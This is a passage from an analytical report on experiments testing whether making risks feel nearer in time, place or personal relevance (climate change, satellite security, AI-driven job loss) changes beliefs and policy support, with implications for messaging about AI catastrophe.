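| Willingness to share climate information (yes or no) | Message to arouse negative emotion | 12.1 percentage points (9.8 to 14.6) | Smaller gain than the emotional message |
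| Trees planted through an effortful task (0 to 8) | None | No message beat the control group | Appeared to reduce planting |

The belief measure also partly measures concern, because three of its four statements were about how serious the problem is, such as "Climate change is a global emergency." The result is therefore evidence on whether nearness makes people take a threat more seriously, as well as on whether it makes them accept that the threat exists.

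The distance message raised average belief by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Average belief was already 85.7, so the message closed about a sixth of the remaining 14.3-point gap. Vlasceanu and colleagues found clear signs of a ceiling in these answers. Many messages had their largest effect on belief among people who were uncertain, and the distance message also increased belief among people who started below 35. This fits the ceiling argument. Across all the outcomes, though, the messages had little effect on sceptics.

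The tree-planting task tested whether people would do something tedious for the climate. Participants searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the organisers paid to plant one tree per completed page. The distance message, the letter, the emotional message and an appeal to work together all appeared to reduce the number of trees planted.

These results may reflect time more than motivation. The messages that reduced planting also took the longest to complete, and people who had already spent several minutes on a message may have wanted to finish the survey. When the researchers adjusted for the time spent, some of the negative effects remained, but five other messages, not including the distance message, now appeared to increase planting. The adjustment is uncertain because people who spend longer on a message may also be more patient with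 a dull task.

### A fairer test of effort

In a later study, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) gave another task to 3,055 of the people who had seen the same messages, in six countries. Participants repeatedly chose between resting for ten seconds and spending the ten seconds clicking boxes as fast as the task demanded. Clicking earned more money for charity but took no longer than resting, which removed the problem of time. Half of the choices benefited a climate charity and the other half a food charity.

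People in the control group worked harder for the food charity than for the climate. After the proximity message, this preference disappeared, and the share of effortful choices for the climate rose by 3.55 percentage points relative to the share for food. This is the best evidence in these studies that such a message can affect what people do as well as what they say.

The evidence is still modest. The result is a difference between two charities, so part of it could come from people doing less for the food charity. Cutler and colleagues also tested each of the 11 messages separately at the usual 5% level. The distance message had a p-value of 0.012, which would not be significant after a strict correction for 11 tests. The researchers excluded nearly half of the 5,866 eligible people who reached the task because they failed comprehension questions or missed too many choices, which raises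 the same doubt as the exclusions in the Texas experiment.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this work. Nobel and Hiscox (2025), in *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, weigh the trial in 63 countries against the sceptical reviews and conclude that attempts to make climate change seem closer are still "promising and empirically supported". In their experiment, naming the reader's suburb in an email about bushfires raised clicks on a link from 0.48% to 0.96%. Van Valkengoed and colleagues think policymakers may be wasting effort on campaigns to make climate change seem closer.

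Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different outcomes. The distance message did best on belief, whereas the sceptical review was about whether reducing distance leads to climate action. The trial gives little support to proximity messages on that question, because the message reduced effortful behaviour on the trial's only measure of it. Clicking on a link about protecting one's own house is a third kind of outcome, a step towards adaptation, and the surveys of farmers also suggest that local worries matter for adaptation.

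Sample size explains more of the gap. Suppose the answers about belief had a standard deviation of 20 to 25 points. The gain of 2.3 points would then be an effect of around 0.1 standard deviations, close to the average of 0.08 that Rode and colleagues found for all messages. With nearly 5,000 people for each message, the trial could easily detect an effect of that size. An experiment with 100 people in each group would detect it only about one time in ten. Thirty such experiments would detect it about three times, so the gain from the trial's best message and the poor record in the review could both be accurate.

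The comparison groups also differ. The trial compared the distance message with a passage from a novel, whereas many of the experiments that Maiella and colleagues reviewed compared a near version with a far one. The 2.3 points therefore include any effect of reading about climate change at all, and don't show how much more effective a near version would be than a far one.

The messages also combined several elements. Participants who read the distance message learned that the threat was immediate and local, and then reflected on what it meant for them. Any of these could have produced the gain in belief. The letter is even harder to classify. Nobel and Hiscox say it reduces social distance because it connects the writer with someone in a later generation. But writing it also involves thinking about the distant future and one's own reputation in it, and people may support a policy because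 they have just described themselves as someone who protects the planet.

The trial didn't measure how distant climate change felt to participants, so its results can't show whether the distance message worked by making climate change feel nearer. It may not have, because Seger, Burkardt and colleagues found in *Whose house is on fire* that messages meant to bring climate change closer had inconsistent effects on how distant it felt.

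## Whether attitudes follow when a risk feels nearer

When a proximity message fails to raise support for a policy, readers may not have come to see the risk as nearer, or they may have done so without changing their opinions. Campaigners need to know which happened, because a better-written message could help only in the first case. Several studies can help distinguish the two cases because they measured how near the risk felt to readers, or something similar.

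### When the risk feels no nearer

The hurricane messages in Texas and the rainfall videos in Perth did not change how distant the risk felt. Seger and colleagues found inconsistent results with messages about both social closeness and time.

Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2024), in *Going the distance?*, thought the usual messages also needed to ask people to relate the consequences of climate change to their own direct experience. They told 349 French students about either immediate or distant consequences, and asked some of them to make this connection. The message about immediate consequences made climate change feel nearer only among students who made the connection. Combining that message with the connection to experience also made students see more risk, respond more emotionally and engage more with limiting climate change.

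This is a small study. If the students were split evenly between four versions, each group had about 87 people, which is usually enough to detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The message on its own may have had a smaller effect that the study missed.

The extra step also requires a relevant experience. A student can connect a paragraph about hotter summers with a week when they couldn't sleep in their attic flat. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so a campaigner would have to ask people to imagine one.

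### Letters from 2050

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested the effect of imagined testimony from the future. They recruited American parents with a child aged 15 or under. One group read a dry status report on life in 2050, another read a letter from a stranger living then, and a third read a letter from their own child, now grown up. An AI model wrote the child's letter using the name, age, gender and location the parent had supplied.

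Every group read about two futures, one in which the public had backed a package of climate policies and one in which it had rejected the package. In a sample letter, a 35-year-old called Pat describes getting married under trees planted in the 2030s. In the other future, the wedding has to move indoors because of bad air.

The researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. On a 7-point scale of support for the policy package, parents who read the stranger's letter scored 0.01 points lower than those who read the report, and those who read their child's letter scored 0.05 points lower. The 95% intervals reach only 0.18 and 0.14 points above zero, so any advantage of the letters over the report was probably no more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. Parents could also give a $0.50 bonus to a tree-planting charity. About 46% of the report group did so, compared with 50% and 51%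 of the letter groups, and chance could easily explain the gap.

The letters raised empathy with people living in 2050, which averaged 5.90 out of 7 after the stranger's letter and 5.81 after the child's, compared with 5.28 after the report. But the letters didn't make parents less likely to think that climate change would mostly affect people they didn't know, or less uncertain about its effects. Life in 2050 seemed no more vivid to them, and they reported no more fear, hope, guilt or motivation to act.

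Powdthavee and colleagues treat empathy as one part of psychological distance, but caring about people in 2050 is different from feeling that the danger is close. Answers to the two questions about distance itself did not change. The experiment is therefore good evidence that empathy with future people can rise without raising policy support, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a risk feels nearer.

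The letters may also have made the good future seem less likely. Parents who read them rated its likelihood at 4.29 and 4.40 out of 7, compared with 4.70 among parents who read the report. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the finding is tentative. But a chatty letter about butterflies returning to a dustbowl could plausibly sound too good to be true.

The analysis excluded anyone who didn't open both futures, which reduced the sample from 2,422 to 1,654. About 660 parents remained in the report group, but only 514 and 480 in the letter groups. If the groups started out equal, roughly 80% of the report group opened both futures, compared with about 60% of the letter groups. Parents willing to read two long letters about the climate were probably more interested in the subject than average, which should have made the letters look more effective than they were. However, support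 was already high, at 5.78 out of 7 in the report group, so there was little room for it to rise, which may have hidden some of the effect.

Vlasceanu and colleagues had more success with letters, but their participants wrote the letters themselves, and the control group read a passage from a novel rather than a climate report. The gain was also small, perhaps 0.1 of a standard deviation. The experiment with parents could usually detect only effects of about 0.17 or more, so the two results are compatible.

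### When an issue feels closer

Ashkinaze and colleagues built a story-writing tool, the As-If Machine, that reliably made issues feel closer, so their experiments can test whether attitudes change as a result. Participants first answered questions about their lives. The system wrote the opening of a story in which a policy failure affected them, predicted what would happen next and turned that prediction into a plot. Participants then wrote the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggested how each sentence might continue. They accepted about one suggestion in six.

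The researchers ran the science funding experiment in April 2026 with 1,007 Americans and the satellite cybersecurity experiment in August with 894. One comparison group read an expert's story on the same issue. The science funding story was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new immunotherapy, and the satellite story was a NATO scenario about the everyday effects of an attack. The other comparison group used the tool to write about something unrelated.

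The table gives the gains from the personalised stories in standard deviations. The last column is the gain in attitudes divided by the gain in closeness.

| Issue | Comparison group | Gain in closeness | Gain in attitudes | Attitudes ÷ closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.1 |
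| Satellite cybersecurity | Expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 | 1.4 |
| Satellite cybersecurity | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.7 |

Attitudes to satellites changed several times as much as attitudes to science funding, even though both issues came to feel closer by almost the same amount. Closeness alone therefore doesn't explain why people changed their minds.

The table also gives a rough idea of the effect of reading an ordinary text, which matters because few campaigns can get people to write stories. Subtracting the rows for each issue compares the expert's story with unrelated writing. The experts' stories made science funding feel about 0.44 standard deviations closer and satellite security about 0.52 closer. But attitudes were 0.06 lower for science funding and about 0.12 higher for satellite security, and neither difference is distinguishable from chance.

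Schuldt and colleagues' experiment on the Maldives, which ENN covers in *So close yet so far*, had a similar result. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe the wider record as inconsistent. The studies they cite include *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?* (Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues, 2026), a pair of meta-analyses covering surveys and experiments.

"Closer" can mean different things here. Powdthavee and colleagues report that *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) concluded that researchers define and measure distance inconsistently. In the science experiment, participants rated how clearly they could imagine funding cuts affecting them and how relevant funding felt to their lives. The satellite questions were similar, and none asked when an attack might happen or how likely it was, so a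 participant could give the highest rating for closeness and still think no attack would ever come.

### Why satellites changed more minds

The researchers changed the questions between the two experiments. In the science funding experiment, they measured attitudes by asking participants how much American science had benefited them personally and what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. The answers moved so little that the researchers couldn't tell whether the stories had failed or the questions had missed the effect. In the satellite experiment, they used seven sliders covering the importance of the issue, spending on it and willingness to vote against people who would cut that spending.

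This makes the issues harder to compare, but the new questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Compared with unrelated writing, the preferred share of spending for medical research rose by 0.12 standard deviations, which wasn't significant. Support for spending on satellite security rose by 0.56 standard deviations, and willingness to vote against a candidate who would cut satellite security rose from 58 to 72 out of 100.

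Two questions also give a noisier score than seven, and noise makes an effect measured in standard deviations look smaller. But random error would have to account for about 98% of the variation in the science answers to shrink an effect of 0.67 to 0.10, and those answers were too strongly related to felt closeness to contain that much error.

In each experiment, the results depended on how familiar participants already were with the issue, which they rated from 1 to 7 before the task. Among those who chose 1 or 2 for science funding, the personalised story improved attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations over the expert's story and by 0.21 over unrelated writing. Among everyone else, both effects were about zero. The gain over unrelated writing depends on the cutoff, since it falls to 0.15 and is no longer statistically significant when people who chose 3 also count as unfamiliar.

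For satellites, the gains were 0.68 and 0.84 among unfamiliar participants, and 0.47 and 0.53 among the rest. Even people who already knew something about satellite security had larger gains than people who knew almost nothing about science funding. Average familiarity was just under 3 out of 7 for both issues, so it can't explain why the results differed between them.

Ashkinaze and colleagues think people's views on science funding were more settled than their views on satellites. Political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in the comparison groups' attitudes to science funding, compared with 0.7% for satellites. In written feedback, 13.7% of participants in the science experiment indicated they already had a view or knew about the issue, compared with 6.5% in the satellite experiment. Over two years, 493 national news stories mentioned "science funding" and 17 mentioned satellite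 or space cybersecurity. These findings fit their explanation, but the researchers didn't vary how settled people's views were, and the two experiments differed in many other ways.

People may also have learned from the satellite stories how much they rely on satellites. About a third of the substantive comments on what worked mentioned this everyday reliance, and many of those were about card and phone payments. One participant had assumed that satellites didn't matter much to them until they "started navigating a night in my life". Yet the NATO scenario also described everyday consequences and barely changed attitudes. Working out the consequences for one's own evening may persuade people more than reading a list of them, although the experiment didn't separate the effect of writing from the effects of the personal details or the AI's suggestions.

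### How a mediation analysis works

If a story makes an issue feel closer and also improves attitudes, it is tempting to conclude that the closeness improved the attitudes. Researchers investigate this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The calculation is a multiplication:

effect through closeness = (effect of the story on closeness) × (change in attitudes for each unit of closeness)

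Ashkinaze and colleagues combined both experiments and compared the personalised stories with the experts' stories. The personalised stories raised closeness by 0.37 standard deviations. Each standard deviation of closeness was associated with attitudes 0.42 more supportive, after adjusting for which story people had and how absorbed they were in it. The effect through closeness alone was therefore 0.37 × 0.42, or about 0.15. A further 0.05 passed through closeness and then absorption. Together these routes accounted for 59% of the stories' effect on attitudes.

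The two numbers in the multiplication come from different kinds of evidence. The 0.37 is an experimental result, because people were randomly assigned to the stories. The 0.42 comes from comparing people who felt closer to the issue afterwards with people who felt less close. Those groups weren't randomly assigned, so they may have differed before reading the stories. For example, someone with a chronic illness may find a story about waiting for a specialist highly relevant and may also have supported medical research for years. Their closeness and their support would go together even if neither caused the other.

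Support could also make the risk feel nearer, just as worry may have made climate change feel near to the Texans. The participants answered both sets of questions in one sitting, so their answers can't show which came first.

The science experiment shows how misleading the multiplication can be. In the analysis, the story improved attitudes by 0.33 standard deviations through closeness, compared with unrelated writing, but attitudes rose by only 0.10 overall. Both figures can be right only if the story also *reduced* support by 0.23 in some other way. The analysis of the letters has the same problem. The stranger's letter raised empathy by 0.63 points, and each point of empathy went with 0.52 points more support for the policy package, so support should have risen by about 0.33 points. It didn't rise at all, and the model again includes a negative effect to account for the difference, this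 time of 0.31 points.

These negative effects may be real. Many participants in the science experiment found a 14-month wait unbelievable, and some became absorbed in their own predicament and forgot about the policy. But the multiplication may also have exaggerated how much closeness and empathy matter. If the science stories could change attitudes only through closeness, each standard deviation of closeness would raise support by 0.10 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.12 standard deviations. That is less than a third of the figure from comparing people with one another.

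Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown causation. They calculated that a hidden influence on both closeness and attitudes would remove the estimated effect only if it created a correlation between the two of about 0.4 for science funding and about 0.6 for satellites. Those are high thresholds, especially for satellites, but the calculation can't show whether such an influence exists.

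Researchers can't randomly assign how near a risk feels, but they could write several messages that give the same facts and raise closeness by different amounts, then check whether attitudes rise in proportion. The satellite experiment is a crude version of this test. Compared with unrelated writing, the expert's story raised closeness more than half as much as the personalised story did, but raised attitudes less than a fifth as much. A simple proportional effect is therefore unlikely, though closeness could still play a role, since the stories differed in other ways and closeness may matter only once it is strong.

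### A catastrophe nobody has experienced

Neither the letters nor the As-If Machine experiments dealt with AI catastrophe, and it is unclear which of the tested issues it most resembles. Someone who has never thought about limits on AI development may be as open to persuasion as the participants were on satellites, but someone who already has firm views on technology companies or regulation may react more like the participants who knew about science funding. Most of the gain in closeness came at the bottom of the scale, as fewer people felt that the issue had very little to do with their lives. That is encouraging for anyone trying to reach people who have never felt that extinction through AI concerns them personally.

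Satellite failure is also easier to picture than AI catastrophe. Participants already used card payments and navigation, so once they saw that these relied on satellites, they could easily imagine the failure. They couldn't connect human extinction to a familiar routine in the same way, and they would first have to believe that it could happen.

Of the 78 substantive comments on what didn't work in the satellite stories, 29 called the scenario implausible, and one participant found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Attitudes still changed a good deal on average, so a story can be effective despite some disbelief. But these stories described a bad day without phones or bank cards, and readers would probably be more sceptical of one in which everyone dies. More detail might help some readers picture the catastrophe but give others a specific claim to reject, as the 14-month wait did.

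A story that feels personal can also leave the policy unexplained. About one in six of the critical comments on the satellite stories were complaints that the stories described the disruption without explaining its cause or how to prevent it. A story about AI catastrophe could leave readers frightened for their families but no more convinced that a limit on AI development would protect them. A useful experiment would therefore measure separately how near the catastrophe feels, how likely people think it is and whether they believe the proposed limit would work. Repeating the measurements some weeks later would also help, since Ashkinaze and colleagues measured attitudes only immediately after the writing task.

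## Messages that bring the date of advanced AI closer

Campaigners can make extinction seem closer in time, though not in place, by giving it an early date, as Jacob Coxon did with "by the end of the decade". Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the most direct test of early dates, but their messages were about job loss, so the results apply to catastrophe only indirectly. Even for job loss, the early dates had little effect.

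### Job loss by 2026, 2030 or 2060

Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to make it possible to replace human workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The message gave the date as 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group got no date.

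Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's jobs, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for policies including limits on automation, retraining programmes and a universal basic income.

The abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, UC Merced, 2025) reports that earlier dates generally didn't raise concern about technological unemployment or support for any of those three policies. The three message groups, pooled, were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were the same.

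The experiment's closest thing to a manipulation check was its question about when automation would happen. Participants who read about the rapid development of AI expected automation somewhat sooner, but UC Merced reports that the dates they were given, including 2026, did not "meaningfully alter" their views on when job losses would occur.

Menon and Zhang link their result to research in which making people feel closer to a risk doesn't necessarily raise support for policies against it. But if the messages barely changed how soon people expected automation, the experiment can't show much about what people would support if they did expect it soon. It is better evidence about whether wording changes how near automation feels, and that effect was weak.

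### Why the latest date seemed to worry people most

The published accounts of the experiment may not agree. UC Merced's news release first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later says that only the 2060 message significantly raised worry about job loss. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 message produced more worry about losing work in the next decade than the 2026 message did.

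These accounts are compatible if all three messages raised worry a little. If Menon and Zhang split their sample evenly, each group had 610 people, and a difference between two groups had to reach about 0.11 standard deviations to be significant. Pooling the messages gives 1,830 people to compare with the control group, which lowers the threshold to about 0.09. Suppose, hypothetically, that the 2026 and 2030 messages each raised worry by 0.08 standard deviations and the 2060 message raised it by 0.13. Only the 2060 message would be significant by itself, but the pooled average of 0.097 would also be significant, which matches the pattern in these accounts.

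In that example, the early dates made people slightly more anxious than the control group, but no more anxious than people who read "2060". The gap between the 2060 and 2026 messages is only 0.05, less than half the size needed for statistical significance. A significant result for one message and a non-significant result for another don't show that the first worked better, so this experiment doesn't establish that late dates worry people more than early ones.

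The choice of date probably didn't matter much. But the experiment could usually detect only differences of 0.16 standard deviations or more, so it would probably have missed the difference if an early date had raised worry by 0.05 or even 0.10 standard deviations more than a late one.

The policy estimate is a little more precise because it pools the messages. If it was close to zero, its 95% interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.09, which would rule out a large shift. But if the messages raised concern by 0.10 and half of that carried over to policy support, support would rise by 0.05, and detecting that reliably would take nearly 6,300 people in each group.

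Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) reports a similar result from three earlier experiments, none of which depended on a date. Making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. The dates may therefore have had little to do with why views on policy did not shift in 2024.

### Whether readers believed the early dates

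Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 message may have raised worry because it seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. Expert forecasts at the time make this plausible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), posted two months before the experiment, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecasts gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to do several specific tasks by 2028, such as building a payment processing site from scratch. The prediction that AI would replace nurses and teachers by 2026 was much bolder. Few participants would have known about the survey, but they could compare the claim with what they saw at work.

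However, disbelief in the 2026 date can't explain why a message about 2060 would raise worry. Readers who dismissed the 2026 date should have answered much like the control group, and those who believed the 2060 date should have expected to be safe for decades. A rise in worry is especially puzzling if the question was about losing work in the next ten years, as ScienceBlog reports.

One possible explanation is that even a distant date may make the threat seem more likely. Someone who had assumed that AI would never do their job might accept that it could by 2060, and then wonder whether it might happen sooner. Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found the forecasts, so this is a guess.

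People seem to listen to what experts predict about work, though they may accept reassurance more readily than a warning. In *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024), most American and German respondents saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, and a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Scientific information on the likely effects of automation reduced these concerns. Responses to the information also depended on what people already believed about the future of work.

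A third possibility is that the early dates weren't news to people. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, the median American expected AI with "general intelligence" in two years and human-level AI in five, according to *Public Opinion on AI Safety*. A person who expected human-level AI by 2028 would have learned nothing alarming from a message that gave 2030. This is a version of the ceiling argument about climate change, and it may explain part of the weak effect of the early dates. By the same reasoning, though, the 2060 message should have reassured people, and it apparently didn't.

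Answers about human-level AI may also be a poor guide to what people expect at work. In the same survey, 20% of respondents thought some AIs were already sentient, so many probably had only a loose idea of what the terms meant. A nurse could expect human-level AI within five years and still assume that hospitals would need nurses for another thirty years.

An experiment could separate these explanations by asking people for their own forecast before they read anything. Menon and Zhang asked only afterwards, so they couldn't tell which readers found 2030 surprisingly early and which found it late. It would also help to ask readers how believable they found the forecast, and to attribute the same date to different sources.

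### Moving partway towards a date

People rarely replace their own forecast with one they have just read. More often they move some of the way towards it:

new forecast = old forecast + weight × (date in the message − old forecast)

Someone who expects AI to replace most workers in 2045 might read that it will happen in 2030, 15 years earlier. If they give the message a weight of one-fifth, their forecast moves by three years, to 2042. The message seems dramatic, but it changes their forecast only slightly.

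A reader who moves only one-fifth of the way toward a forecast in the news may be responding reasonably. Suppose their uncertainty about their own forecast has a standard deviation of 10 years, and they think forecasts in the news have errors with a standard deviation of 20 years. If the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best weight to give the message is 10² ÷ (10² + 20²), or one-fifth. A reader who is less sure of their own forecast should move further, giving the message a weight of one-half if their own uncertainty is also 20 years.

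The table shows how two readers would respond to Menon and Zhang's dates if both gave the message a weight of one-fifth.

| Date in the message | Reader who expected 2045 | Reader who expected 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.8 years sooner | 0.4 years sooner |
| 2030 | 3.0 years sooner | 0.4 years later |
| 2060 | 3.0 years later | 6.4 years later |

A message that dates advanced AI to 2030 makes it seem slightly farther away to a reader who already expected it slightly sooner. The same message can make it seem nearer to other readers, and averaging the two groups would hide this difference.

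The 2026 and 2060 messages are 34 years apart, but readers who start with the same estimate end up only 6.8 years apart. If expecting advanced AI a decade sooner raised worry by 0.2 standard deviations (again an invented figure), the two groups' worry would differ by about 0.14 standard deviations. An experiment with 610 people per group would miss a difference that size nearly a third of the time. The difference would be smaller if readers found 2026 so implausible that they gave it less weight than 2060.

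The formula doesn't work for people who think AI will never replace most workers, because they have no expected date to move. For them, any date, even 2060, brings the event closer. If Menon and Zhang's sample included enough of these people, that could explain why the messages raised concern overall even though the choice of date made little difference.

### Time frames in other experiments

Some years earlier, for *Trend across time*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, asked Americans whether they agreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated. Different versions of the question referred to the next 10, 20 or 50 years, or gave no time frame. Agreement appeared to rise slightly with longer periods, but the differences weren't significant.

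The researchers had expected people to be more pessimistic about the distant future, when AI could do more. They suggest that people may expect disruption over the next ten years and then some adjustment by institutions. This fits their finding that the median American saw a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence within a decade.

The experiment was a weak test, though. About a quarter of people in each group answered "don't know". If the 2,000 respondents in GovAI's *Appendix C* were split evenly among the four groups, about 375 people per group gave a usable answer, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The experiment also changed only the period in a question, and didn't tell people that something would happen by a certain date.

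Climate experiments have had little more success with bringing dates closer. Wang and colleagues varied the dates of drought in Perth, but this didn't change how distant climate change felt. Menon and Zhang's study was a more sensitive test, because its groups were almost seven times as large. Soliman and colleagues found that nearness in time had an effect only when they added a message about what other people do.

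In the experiment by Rickard and colleagues, New York liberals responded best to a message set in 2066, which resembles the 2060 result for AI. This similarity is weak evidence of a pattern, because the experiment divided a small sample between two places and several versions of the message, and the result applies only to one political group. With so many comparisons, at least one is likely to look impressive by chance. A late date may also appeal to people for reasons unrelated to fear, such as making the costs of a policy seem farther off.

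### What job loss can show about catastrophe

No experiment on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, seems to give randomly assigned groups different dates for an AI catastrophe. The closest recent evidence is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), in which 89 people answered the same questions before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on extinction through AI. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

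Attendees who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of these, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it. The formula would predict this difference if the less knowledgeable attendees were less sure of their own views and so gave more weight to what they heard.

The event shows that some people's views on catastrophe can change a good deal in one sitting, but we can't tell from it why they changed. There was no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and people may have given the answers they thought were expected. The researchers also didn't vary the date, so the increase is no evidence that an early date would have the same effect. An hour or more of argument is also a much stronger treatment than a paragraph that mentions a year.

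If the date made little difference even to warnings about job loss, as Menon and Zhang's result suggests, campaigners have less reason to expect it to matter for warnings about catastrophe. A late date should weaken a warning about jobs more than a warning about extinction, because many people will have stopped working by then. Someone who was 50 in 2024 will be 86 in 2060 and will have no job to lose, but extinction in 2060 would still kill that person's grandchildren.

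On the other hand, extinction is far worse than unemployment. People who lose their jobs can expect to retrain or live on benefits, and they can hope that society will adjust, as GovAI's respondents may have done. None of this applies to extinction, so believing it could come by 2030 might cause alarm that no message about jobs could. But Trippenbach and colleagues cite research in which people reminded of their own death tend to minimise, avoid or reject what they have heard. An early date for extinction could provoke more of that reaction than an early date for job loss.

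Giving an early date could also fail to raise concern about the near future if it makes the warning less believable. A reader might think there is a 5% chance that AI will ever cause a catastrophe, with a third of that risk falling before 2040, which makes the chance by 2040 about 1.7%. A warning about 2030 might then persuade them that two-thirds of the risk falls before 2040, but seem so alarmist that they halve their overall estimate to 2.5%. The chance by 2040 is still about 1.7%, so the reader expects any catastrophe to come sooner but has no more reason to worry about one before 2040.

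The policies also differ in timing. Retraining and a basic income help people after AI has taken their jobs, whereas a limit meant to prevent a catastrophe has to be in place beforehand, so an early date matters more in practice. Menon and Zhang's question about limits on automation is the closest match to such a limit, and support for those limits didn't rise. But many people want limits on advanced AI without hearing any date. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans (*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, 2024). A warning about dates would have to persuade the remaining minority or make existing supporters care more, and a question that only asks whether people approve would miss the second effect.

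A version of Menon and Zhang's experiment that focused on catastrophe, with three dates and a control group, would need about 6,300 people in total to reliably detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations.

### How the 2024 result may have aged

Menon and Zhang did their fieldwork in March 2024, 19 months before UC Merced announced the article in October 2025, and the public has had much more experience of AI since then. Their earliest date, 2026, is the current year, and 2030, which was six years away for their participants, is now about four years away. Readers who have watched AI improve quickly may find 2030 more believable than people did in March 2024.

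An early date may also be less surprising to workers now. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that American workers on average put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. Workers who used AI in their jobs and those who didn't gave similar estimates. Menon and Zhang asked different questions, so comparing the two studies can't show whether fear has increased. But someone who already sees a one-in-five chance of losing their job by 2028 may not be much more alarmed by a message about 2030.

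These changes could have opposing effects, making early dates more credible but less surprising. If 2026 ends without AI having replaced workers in most occupations, people who remember forecasts that it would may give the next early date less weight.

The finding on policy is more likely to still hold than the finding on worry. Warnings about automation failed to increase support for policies to help workers in both Baobao Zhang's earlier experiments and the 2024 one, which were about five years apart, with the release of ChatGPT in between. A new experiment would be most useful for retesting the effect on worry, since that depends more on which dates people find believable.

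## Messages about local impacts

Menon and Zhang's messages varied the year in which AI would replace workers but didn't say where it would happen. Climate campaigners have often tried to make a risk seem closer by setting it in the reader's own area. Nearby harm should seem more relevant because it could damage the reader's own house, job or health. Readers may also have an emotional bond to the area, which psychologists call "place attachment", and Nobel and Hiscox argue that people who care strongly about a place will make more effort to protect it.

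Living in a place is different from being attached to it. A tenant who can't wait to leave Phoenix still has a reason to care about next summer's heat there. Someone who left a village in Kerala thirty years ago may grieve over a flood there that can't harm them or anything they own. A message about Phoenix should worry the tenant if concern depends on relevance, and a message about Kerala should worry the emigrant, however far away they live, if it depends on attachment. Campaigners can't tell from a list of addresses how people feel about the place where they live.

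In a thesis on distance and climate change, *Helpful Abstraction, Barrier to Urgency, or Both*, Keller (2023) surveyed people about places they thought climate change was harming. Respondents rated how familiar each place was, how similar its people were to themselves and how much they cared about it. The survey measured concern and worry separately, and respondents with a stronger affinity for affected places were more concerned about climate change but not more worried about it. This is only a correlation, and people who are already concerned may pay more attention to places at risk.

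### The early experiments

Spence and Pidgeon (2010), in *Framing and Communicating Climate Change*, expected local messages to have a drawback, because they could draw attention to the part of the problem that people find least alarming. In earlier surveys, people had rated local environmental problems as less serious than global ones, and some Britons looked forward to better weather from climate change.

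Spence and Pidgeon gave 161 people the same information about climate change, with maps and pictures of possible flooding, but presented the effects as either local or distant. People who read the distant version thought the effects were more severe. However, *How Affinity With Places Affects the Indirect Experience of Climate Extreme Weather* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two versions produced similar levels of fear and similar attitudes to limiting climate change. With about 80 people per version, the experiment could usually detect only differences of about 0.44 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest effect on fear or attitudes.

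Leila Scannell and Robert Gifford's *Personally Relevant Climate Change* (2013) reported the best-known early result in favour of local messages. They gave 324 residents of three regions of British Columbia either a message about local effects, a message about global effects or no message. Residents who received the local message tended to be more engaged with climate change, as did those who were more attached to their area.

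These two results don't show that the local message worked through attachment. Scannell and Gifford assigned the messages at random, but they couldn't assign attachment, and people with strong local ties may differ from their neighbours in many other ways. If attachment explains the effect, a local message should have a larger effect on residents who are strongly attached to the area than on those who aren't.

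Testing that prediction requires a large sample because it means comparing two effects instead of two averages. To detect an effect that is 0.10 standard deviations larger in the more attached half of the sample than in the less attached half, researchers would need about 12,500 people, four times as many as they would need to detect an average effect of 0.10.

The two early studies may both be right, because they measured different things. A reader in Cardiff could think floods in Bangladesh are far worse than local floods and still find the local ones more interesting. But campaigners who want people to take a catastrophe seriously should be wary of a message that makes it seem less severe.

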